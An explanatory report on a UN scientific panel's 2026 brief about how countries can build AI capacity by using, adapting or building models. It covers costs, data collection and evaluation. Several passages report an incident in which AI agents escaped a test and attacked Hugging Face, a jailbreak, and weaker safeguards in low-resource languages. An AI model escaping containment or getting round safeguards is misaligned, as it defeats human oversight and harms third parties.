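# The UN scientific panel's November 2026 brief on building national AI capacity

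## What the brief says and who wrote it

In November 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published a brief on what a country needs in order to benefit from AI. The Panel mainly argues that building one of the world's most capable AI models is only one way to benefit. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency, relays three routes: a country can use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. The Panel argues that the results of any route depend on the country's investment in data, computing power, skills, working practices and institutions.

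The subject of the brief is AI capacity, meaning a country's ability to use, adapt, build, test and govern AI for its own purposes.

### The Panel and its mandate

In 2024, an advisory group to the Secretary-General proposed a UN scientific body on AI, and member states wrote the proposal into the Global Digital Compact, their first general agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created the Panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325. States adopted it by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel.

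The UN General Assembly voted to approve the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed them after an open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions, so 72 of the UN's 193 member states have no recorded vote.

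Panel members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they represent neither a government nor an employer. The 19 women and 21 men come from all five UN regions, and no more than two share a nationality. They include engineers, safety researchers and specialists in policy and ethics. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize.

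The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It cannot set rules or enforce standards, and its reports are meant to be useful to policymakers without telling them which policy to adopt. Its mandate, as quoted by South Centre, includes "informing and improving capacity-building efforts", which covers the subject of the November brief.

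The General Assembly requires the Panel to write one report a year surveying the whole field. The Panel presents it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. The Panel may also write thematic briefs, each on a single issue of concern, whenever it sees the need. The next annual report is due for a Dialogue session in New York in May 2027, and until then briefs are the Panel's main way of publishing findings.

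Two documents came before the brief on capacity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in capabilities. It also says that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The Next Web (2026) reports a warning that poorer countries could be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on.

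The Panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It covered an incident in which AI agents (systems that carry out long series of actions on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had now come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Panel concluded that stopping this one incident gives no assurance about more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

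The capacity brief came two months later, and sources give two dates for it. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary in the UN Innovation Network's online library, has Friday 20 November 2026 at the top. Xinhua's English dispatch has the Panel speaking on Sunday 22 November, and the agency's longer Chinese-language report, *联合国小组：开发前沿模型并非获得AI能力唯一路径* (卢, 2026), says the Panel published the brief that day, the eve of a UN-backed AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. The library date may be the date on the document or only the date given to the entry, so 22 November is the better-supported publication date.

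### Doubts about the Panel

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In June 2026, before the Panel had published any findings, he set out his doubts in the Council's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. It compares the Panel with two older bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its counterpart for biodiversity. In both, governments help to set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists keep control of the evidence. A full cycle takes six to seven years on climate and three on biodiversity, which is slow but allows for extensive review. The AI panel has a year for its main report, and Oweke points out that its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny. That is a fair reason to treat the November brief as a quick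 expert reading of the evidence, less thoroughly checked than a climate assessment.

Oweke also asks who might pressure the experts. Four of the 40 hold their main position at large US technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. In negotiations over the Panel, developing countries wanted governments to help guide its administration and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution was vague and left open how the Panel would settle its rules of procedure and working methods. The climate and biodiversity bodies left those decisions to a plenary of all their member states.

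The UN's published safeguards address some of this. Members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The Secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the Panel's findings do not need UN approval. But disclosing an interest does not remove it, and not needing UN approval keeps diplomats away from the text but adds no scientific checking. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to place the Secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Yet according to the FAQ, that office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the Secretariat, which includes members from two other UN agencies. The Secretariat's tasks include "other substantive support" when the Panel asks for it.

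The capacity brief itself shows little obvious sign of corporate influence. A company that sells cloud computing would presumably welcome the advice that countries can use existing systems and rent processing power, but it would have less reason to welcome the advice that they should develop their own ability to test a vendor's product and reject it.

The safeguards do not address Salvaggio's (2026) complaint about how the Panel defines AI. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, an essay on the site Tech Policy Press, compares the Panel's definition with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also omits the phrase, though it describes AI as "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy. The Panel's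 definition of July 2026 covers machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

Salvaggio argues that governments will copy this wording, and that a definition with no people in it makes it easier to overlook those responsible. He accepts that some looseness helps a definition outlast technical change. He also quotes a line from the same report that names "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm, and says the definition undermines it. One could just as easily take that line as the better guide to what the Panel thinks. The capacity brief is almost entirely about decisions people make, such as what to buy, what to test and whom to train.

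He also writes that the July report takes its examples of harm mostly from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and its examples of benefit from other kinds of system. The November capacity brief has a similar split. Its documented benefits come from systems built for a single task, while its warnings about language concern general systems that work well in English. A reader who thinks of both simply as "AI" could easily mistake a good result in reading X-rays for evidence about chatbots.

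### The terms behind the findings

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and only to a small extent from rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, a training program gives it a piece of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After a great many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text of the kind it trained on. It will be much weaker on kinds of text that were rare in the training data, so low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech, start at a disadvantage.

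Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. Most of it comes from specialised chips called GPUs. Training a large model takes thousands of them working together for weeks or months. Answering one question with the finished model takes very little by comparison, although the total grows with the number of users.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label without changing. Companies generally keep the weights of these models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Customers never hold a copy, and the company can raise the price, alter the model or end the service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer does later. Developers who publish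 the weights often do not publish the training data.

An open-weight model comes with its parameters already set, so its users can continue training it on a smaller set of new data, such as text in a local language or records from local clinics. This is called adaptation, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. A task-specific system does one defined job, such as reading chest X-rays, and may be small enough to run on a single ordinary computer.

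An evaluation set is a fixed collection of questions or tasks for measuring how well a system performs. Because the items stay the same, a ministry can compare two products or see whether last year's product has become worse.

### The findings

The Panel begins by presenting frontier model development as one of several pathways, and UNIN's summary says that countries can choose according to their needs, resources and national priorities. Xinhua quotes part of the reasoning, which is that the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models "remain uncertain". Narrower systems and adapted open-weight models, the Panel argues, let a country build local expertise and benefit from AI now, "thus enabling sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and control without a foreign supplier's permission. The uncertainty is a good reason to hesitate before spending large sums to build a frontier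 model, but a much weaker reason not to buy access to one, which costs little by comparison and which the Panel itself counts among the routes.

The Panel says that the choice of technology should follow from the problem to be solved. One of its members, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, had made the same case two months earlier in a UN News interview, *Africa needs its own AI solutions, not borrowed ones, says expert* (Global Issues, 2026). He said that African countries should first identify their key problems and only then decide on technology, infrastructure and data.

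According to UNIN's summary, applications designed for specific tasks have "already delivered documented benefits" in health and agriculture. This is the brief's firmest claim about benefits, but it covers only two fields and one type of system, and it leaves open how often such projects succeed.

The Panel also says that AI performs substantially worse in many underrepresented languages. In some low-resource languages, users can bypass safety protections more easily, so a system may accept a request it would refuse in English. A government can therefore learn little from good results in English about how a system will treat citizens who speak other languages. The remedy in UNIN's summary is for countries to develop evaluation sets with native speakers.

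According to 卢, quoted in Xinhua's Chinese report, the Panel considers the capacity to evaluate AI systems the cheapest step a country can take and the one with the most leverage. It says local communities should hold the evaluation sets for their own languages. Such tests can expose gaps in performance and safety that international vendors have missed, which gives a country grounds to negotiate, ask for changes or reject the system. Their value multiplies when neighbouring countries share them. The Panel does not prescribe policy, but ranking one option first on cost and leverage comes close to recommending it.

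The brief treats local data similarly. The Panel uses "data layer" to mean a country's usable datasets and the rules and organisations that maintain them. According to Xinhua, the Panel found that this layer and its governance have the highest reuse value of anything a country can invest in, but currently receive the least investment. A country can successfully adapt an open language model at modest cost using carefully selected local data and rented compute. An evaluation set is itself a small dataset, and the native speakers who write it can also help build other datasets, so data and evaluation need not compete for the same budget.

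The last finding is that counts of chips, models and people trained "tell only part of the story", in the words of UNIN's summary. Expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the capacity to evaluate and govern AI also determine whether a country can use it for its own development. Gill made a similar point in July, in a United Nations press release on the preliminary report: "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

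*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) repeats some of the brief's figures from Morocco World News. It reports that about two billion people, 24% of the world's population, were still offline in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. These figures measure access, and the Panel argues that access is not enough. OECD figures in the same article illustrate that argument better, since 83% of the organisation's member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

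Boechat writes in her headline that the Panel is urging countries to build, and in her first sentence she contrasts this with relying mainly on advanced foreign technologies. Both statements go further than the UN's own summary. According to that summary, the brief is meant to inform governments as they assess their capacity and choose a pathway, and the Panel prefers no single route.

According to Xinhua's report, countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by developing narrower systems and models in their own languages, and by insisting on effective guardrails for frontier models before and during deployment. That may be true of risks that come from a country's own choice of system, but it is not true of all risks. Hugging Face was not running the agents that attacked it in July, and the Panel's own September brief warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries.

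## Three routes: using, adapting or building AI models

The three routes divide the work differently between a country and its suppliers. A government that uses an existing system leaves almost all of the technical work to the company that sells it. With an open-weight model, the government runs the system itself and may also train it further. If it builds its own model, it does all of the work. A government doesn't have to pick one route for the whole country, since a health ministry and a tax office may have good reasons to choose differently.

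### Using an existing system

A ministry usually connects to a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A citizen types a question on the ministry's website, the website sends it to the model developer's servers, and the answer comes back in a few seconds. The ministry supplies the website, the official documents the answers should be based on, and staff to check the results. It pays by the token, a word or piece of a word, so a small trial costs very little. The ministry gets immediate access to a model it could not have trained itself.

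The company keeps control of nearly everything else. A country that depends on foreign models, clouds and data can use AI and still lose "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit", according to the Panel's July report, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration*. Much of that loss can go unnoticed. When the company retires the version the ministry tested, the test results no longer apply to its replacement. Some purchased systems avoid the problem. X-ray software, for example, can run on a computer inside the clinic and keep working when the internet fails, though the vendor may still control the licence and updates.

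Access can also end without warning. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

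Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It argued that the jailbreak had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review.

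Customers therefore lost both models for 18 days over a dispute they had no part in. In India, the restrictions led to calls for faster work on sovereign AI. But Anthropic's other models kept working, and a customer with a tested substitute could have switched the same evening. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check any substitute against their own validation procedures and data rules before switching. A ministry that had never tested a second model would have had to do those checks while its service was down.

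### Running or adapting an open-weight model

A country can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot suddenly cut off access, but the country has to find machines and people to run it. The machines' chips must hold all of the model's parameters in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and many data-centre chips hold only 80. Storing each parameter in half a byte shrinks the model to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters and need about 500 gigabytes even after that compression.

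Downloading an open model's weights is typically free, so most of the cost is for machines and engineers. Adapting the model adds the cost of preparing local data and of a training run much shorter than the original. A government without its own machines can pay a hosting company by the token, much as it would pay for a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Several hosts can offer the same open model, so a customer can switch hosts without changing models.

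When this route fails, a shortage of people may well be the reason. There may be no vendor to call when the system breaks, and the government has to block abusive requests and fix security holes itself. If the two engineers who understand the system leave, the service may stop, just as it would if a supplier withdrew it. When a better open model comes out, the country must either adapt and test the new model or keep using the old one.

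The country also gives up some quality, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months, based on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many standard tests. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

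Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, also estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long a person would need, and got 4.4 months. It concludes that either kind of model is adequate for jobs of under eight hours. Mozilla has an interest in that conclusion, but Cloutier and colleagues, who analyse the AI industry for paying subscribers, came to a similar view in August. They write that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rise in revenue. They say nobody had used DeepSeek R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work.

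For most public services, a lag of three or four months hardly matters. If the best closed models of last summer could explain a pension form, a leading open model can probably do so now. But the gap could be larger in practice, because the figures are for the strongest open models and a country with few chips will probably run a smaller, weaker one. The lag on general tests is also a poor guide to languages those tests barely cover, where a closed model could be a year ahead or no better at all.

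### Building a model from scratch

Few governments have trained a large model. According to the Panel's July report, as cited in Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), 91% of notable AI models came from the private sector.

Switzerland is one of the exceptions. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train a language model called Apertus, which they released in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. The developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of having AI companies collect their text. As Mozilla notes, they published the data and the training code along with the weights.

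As a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the larger version of Apertus, that is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. According to the developers' technical report, the main training run took roughly six million chip-hours, on as many as 4,096 chips at once. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $12 million, not counting salaries, data preparation and failed experiments. Switzerland didn't have to rent, because it already had a public supercomputer with enough chips.

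In the same report, the developers compared Apertus with other models on standard tests of general language understanding. The larger version averaged about 67%, about two points below a similar model from the Chinese company Alibaba and level with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had released as an open-weight model in July 2024. But the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus scored within about two points of the larger one, which is almost nine times its size. Because the tests barely separate the two, they are weak evidence that Apertus had caught up with Llama.

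Switzerland, a rich country with strong universities and its own supercomputer, built a model that on easy tests roughly matched one anyone could have downloaded 14 months earlier. That is a poor return if capability is the only measure. But Switzerland also got a model whose researchers can see exactly what it was trained on, a data policy that respects the wishes of website owners, and a group of people in public institutions who know how to train a large model. These are good reasons to build a model even if it will not be the best chatbot.

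The main risk of this route is that a country pays for one model and then can't afford its successor. Developers elsewhere release better models every few months, so a national model soon becomes outdated unless the country renews it. The Panel acknowledged in its July report how hard it is for a single state to keep up. According to Tech Policy Press, the Panel wrote that advanced AI increasingly requires "coalitions of countries or major stakeholders" to pool their data, money, computing power, energy and talent.

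Building a model can also be a much smaller project. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model fits on the phone. Neither project needed a supercomputer on the Swiss scale. The Panel presumably has projects like these in mind when it recommends narrower systems. Far more countries can build models of this kind.

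### Choosing between the routes

According to Xinhua, the Panel's rule is that a country should choose technology to suit the problem, its resources and its national priorities. Suppose an island state of 600,000 people wants a tool for its public clinics and a chatbot for public services. It has eight clinics, one radiologist, a government computing office with a staff of twelve, and an official language that few outsiders speak.

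Chest X-rays at the clinics wait weeks for the radiologist, and meanwhile patients with tuberculosis infect others. The clinics need a program that picks out the most suspicious images for the radiologist to read first. Companies already sell such programs, and the local language hardly matters because the input is a picture. The island probably also has too few confirmed cases to both train and test its own system. It should therefore buy a program. Before the government signs anything, the radiologist should run the program on several hundred old X-rays with known diagnoses from the clinics' own machines, because accuracy can drop on images from unfamiliar equipment.

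The chatbot is harder. People are queuing at government offices to ask which form they need, and a clearer website might shorten the queues without any AI. If it wouldn't, the computing office needs a model that writes the local language well and keeps to the law. A search program can find the relevant passages in official documents and pass them to the model with each question, so the island may not need to train the model further.

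If each resident asks five questions a year, three million in all, and each question uses 3,000 tokens including the documents, the chatbot would use nine billion tokens a year. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the island would pay $27,000. Renting eight chips around the clock at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $140,000 a year, however few people used the chatbot. A country this small therefore has good reason to pay by the token, even for an open model.

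The office could test a closed model and a hosted open one on a few hundred realistic questions written by native speakers. If the two do about equally well, the open model is the better choice, because the island can move it to another host or run it locally. If the closed model is much better in the local language, the island could use that one and keep the open model ready as a substitute. National priorities might outweigh the test results. For example, if the law forbids sending citizens' questions abroad, the office has to run an open model on local machines, which could cost about five times as much.

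Training a new large language model would make no sense for either project, though the rule doesn't strictly exclude it. As reported, the Panel does not rank the problem, the resources and the priorities by importance, so a minister who wants a national model for prestige can call it a national priority. The rule is more useful against the more common mistake of buying the technology first and looking for a use afterwards.

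### Sovereign AI and foreign suppliers

The Panel claims that narrower systems and adapted open-weight models enable sovereign AI, and this is largely right about the model itself. If a ministry had been running a downloaded model on its own machines in June 2026, an order to the developer would not have stopped it, but the ministry would still have depended on foreigners for other parts of the system.

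Some developers' licences attach conditions to the use of their model weights, so a government lawyer should read the terms before the engineers start work. Tech Policy Press also points out that a country can have domestic firms build its data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. Such a country gains AI capacity without necessarily gaining more control over it.

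There is some tension between the Panel's publications. In November it said that countries can adapt language models with rented compute, which may well be in another country. In July it had said that states increasingly need computing infrastructure within their borders, public or private, to keep their autonomy. Both can be true if one separates training from daily use. A country can rent foreign machines for a short training run and then take the finished weights home. But if a foreign company also runs the public service every day, it can switch that service off, even though the model is open.

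Governments that use open models also depend on developers to keep releasing new ones. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, lists the ten most important open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026. Nine are from Chinese companies and the other is from OpenAI. A government that turns to open models to become less dependent on American companies will therefore often rely on Chinese ones instead. This dependence is looser, because a developer can't take back a model the government has already downloaded, but the developer can decide not to publish the next one. Governments could also restrict publication. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

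A government can't learn from a model's weights what data the model was trained on, either. Lambert distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code so others can study or reproduce the work. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A government can test how such a model answers questions about a border dispute, but it can't look up which training texts those answers came from. Countries that care about this can adapt a fully open model such as Apertus, though it would probably be less capable.

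"Enabling" is a fair description of open models, though downloading one does not make a country independent. Open models protect a country against losing the AI it already has, but much less against a shortage of chips or against falling behind when developers stop publishing. For a small state, the most affordable protection may be a second, already tested model that it can switch to within a day.

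### Which risks a country can sidestep

The Panel's claim that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" is strongest for narrow systems. A program that produces only a tuberculosis score for an X-ray can't give someone a false pension rule or help them write malware. It can still miss a sick patient, but the clinic can measure how often that happens. A chatbot is also less likely to give citizens wrong or unsafe answers if native speakers have tested it. The Panel's claim is reasonable for all of these risks because they come from a country's own decisions about what to install.

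Adapting an open model shifts some risks onto the government. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and correct faults centrally, but a government running an open model on its own machines has to do this itself. Further training can also weaken the original developer's safeguards.

Other risks come from abroad, however carefully a government chooses its own AI systems. An attacker with a capable model can target anyone with an internet connection through automated fraud or a cyberattack. According to Global Issues, the Panel warned in its July report that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to the misuse of AI because it has limited capacity to reduce the harm.

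Open weights make this harder to control, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. This protects ministries from a sudden cut-off, but it also lets criminals keep their copies. Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity suggests that the hacking capabilities of the best closed models become available to anyone with enough hardware about six or seven months later.

The Panel's first brief is also hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the "sidestep" claim. It defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down a system that acts on its own. According to the Panel's press release, the brief raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, not just one for companies. Guardrails that a small country places on its own use of frontier models could not have stopped the agents that escaped from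 OpenAI's test.

Such a country can keep its own computer systems secure and press other governments for better rules. In the same press release, Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel who works on AI safety, points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Lu adds that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Most of these practices would also have to apply in the countries where companies develop the agents, and few small states have much influence there.

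## Local data and how it is used to adapt an open model

According to Xinhua, the Panel ranks the data layer highest for reuse value and finds that it attracts the least investment. Data is more reusable partly because it lasts longer. A GPU becomes outdated in a few years and a language model can fall behind in months, but a recording of a farmer describing a sick goat in Setswana can still be used to train later models.

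### Why one dataset can serve many models

Different models can also learn from the same recordings. In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, which they used to train three quite different speech recognition models. The collection is the South African part of African Next Voices, whose partners in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*. Developers elsewhere have used African Next Voices too. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents an open speech model for more than 1,600 languages, lists it under partner-created data. The South African team also keeps 5% of its recordings private to test future products.

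Not every dataset transfers this well. Marivate and colleagues compared their new collection with NCHLT, an older South African one in which people mostly read sentences aloud in controlled conditions. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said. A model trained on NCHLT had an error rate of 14% on NCHLT's own recordings but 71% on the new collection. The same kind of model trained on the new collection, which includes spontaneous speech, had an error rate of 24% on that collection and 29% on NCHLT. A country that pays for the cheapest recordings may therefore get data that is of little use for other kinds of speech.

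People also have to know about a dataset and want it. India's public platform for AI data, AIKosh, had over 5,500 datasets and 26,000 downloads by December 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. That is an average of fewer than five downloads per dataset, which suggests that many of the datasets have few users, although a single download can be very useful. Data Stewards' *The Overlooked Importance of Data Reuse in AI Infrastructure* argues that such programmes fail because organisations don't join, or don't stay, unless the programme offers them something they need.

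### How much countries spend on data

India publishes a budget detailed enough to test the Panel's claim about scarce investment. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to a member of parliament, compute gets ₹4,563 crore, or 44% of the total, and the datasets platform gets just under ₹200 crore, or 1.9%.

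The mission's Safe & Trusted AI section gets even less than data, at ₹20 crore, a tenth of the budget for datasets. The datasets budget also understates spending on data, because the mission's innovation centre is meant to develop models from India-specific data and may pay for some of it, and Bhashini, the government's language translation programme, has its own budget. Even so, this other spending would have to be very large to close a gap of 23 to 1. Actual spending seems no better balanced. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis from a think tank in Bangalore, finds that most of the money so far seems to have gone to compute subsidies.

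Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that this is a mistake. He judges a subsidy by whether the thing it funds would happen anyway. Large companies compete to make computing cheaper, so its price falls every year whatever India pays, and the chips are nearly worthless within about eight years. Nobody is competing in the same way to record India's smaller languages.

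Sahdev is right about chips, but some of the data would also be collected without Indian public money. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district in India, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. Sahdev's argument is strongest for languages whose speakers are too few or too poor to interest a company. It also assumes that researchers can get chips in the meantime, which was not a safe assumption in 2024.

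No one seems to have added up global spending on data, but the public figures support the Panel's view. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) lists $4 billion from Amazon for cloud infrastructure in Chile and $300 million from Microsoft for South Africa. African Next Voices, a speech archive, ran on a $2.2 million grant. The comparison is a little unfair because Amazon expects to earn its money back and a speech archive earns nothing, but that is also why data depends so heavily on governments and charities.

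More money is coming. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming, and a week later it announced a coalition on language data. The foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) reports 60 initial signatories, including governments and frontier AI companies. In August the African programme LINGUA Africa chose 26 projects covering more than 50 languages, according to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026).

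The Panel's claim that data has the *highest* reuse value is harder to check. Velasco and colleagues say that no published research establishes the best order in which to invest in data, algorithms and compute, and that a shortage of any one holds back the others. They do recommend a separate budget line for data collection, so that it doesn't have to compete with more visible projects.

### Collecting and cleaning the data

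*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how to make a speech dataset. The team, led from Maseno University in Kenya, recorded 3,005 hours in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. They wanted about three-quarters of the speech to be spontaneous because people don't talk the way they read, although reading prepared sentences produces clean audio quickly. To prompt spontaneous speech, they wrote 4,727 questions and gathered 5,469 pictures for people to talk about, with the largest share on farming and food.

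Respected local people recruited the speakers, who recorded themselves on their phones, with up to 90 seconds for each answer. The app checked for background noise before accepting a clip. Native speakers then listened to the clips and rejected 6% to 17% of the spontaneous ones, depending on the language, mostly for poor sound. Transcribers typed out what they heard word for word and marked every switch into another language. A second group checked their work, and the team had 10% of the transcripts verified twice to serve as a reliable standard for testing.

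Many of the problems were practical. The app crashed, used a lot of mobile data and did not run properly on older budget phones. Many people didn't want to hand over their ID numbers, and some expected cash as soon as they had finished. The team set quotas for age and sex but still found too few people over 50, and 64% of the contributors had some higher education. A model trained on these recordings may well understand younger, educated speakers better than older speakers with less education.

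Speakers earned about $16 for every hour of audio that passed the checks, and transcribers about $38 an hour. If the second rate is also per hour of audio, an hour of transcribed speech costs $54 before reviewers, travel, software and salaries. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) estimates the full cost at more than $100 to $150 an hour even in the best case. It also cites NaijaVoices, a collection in three Nigerian languages, whose makers put its true cost at more than $600,000 for 1,800 hours, or about $330 an hour. The Gates Foundation's grant for African Next Voices works out to $244 for each of the project's 9,000 hours, but Meta also gave money, according to The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025), so the real figure is higher.

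One way to save money on speech data is to leave some recordings untranscribed, because recording costs less than transcription and a speech model can learn a good deal about the sounds of a language from audio alone. For this reason, the collection of African-language speech described in *WAXAL* (2026) includes about 11,760 hours of untranscribed audio. Another way is to have a computer read text aloud in an artificial voice. *Synthetic Voice Data* reports that this costs less than 1% as much as recording people, and recommends it as a supplement. For a language with no recordings, it can't be much more than a supplement, because the artificial voice has to learn from human speech.

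Text needs a different kind of cleaning. Engineers remove web code, duplicate pages, names and phone numbers, and check that each document is in the right language. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss. Marivate and colleagues took sentences for reading aloud from magazines, government publications and Wikipedia, and some English ones ended up in the isiZulu set. At least one speaker translated the English into isiZulu while reading. The model transcribed the isiZulu correctly, but the test marked it wrong because the reference text was in English.

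### Continuing the training on local text

Engineers adapt a speech model by training it further on recordings and their transcripts. For a language model, they usually start with plain text, continuing an open-weight model's next-word training on newspapers, textbooks and court judgments in the local language. The model already learned a lot about grammar, arithmetic and the world in its original training, so it has much less to learn than a new model would.

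The rule of thumb from the Swiss example gives the cost: six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens of local text, the sum is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

A modern data-centre GPU can manage around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so one chip would need about 167 hours for the run. Eight chips would finish in a day. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the run costs about $330. At India's subsidised rate, which Sahdev gives as ₹65 an hour, it would cost roughly $120, provided the chips are equally fast. Even if the engineers discard nine runs before getting a good one, the total is a few thousand dollars.

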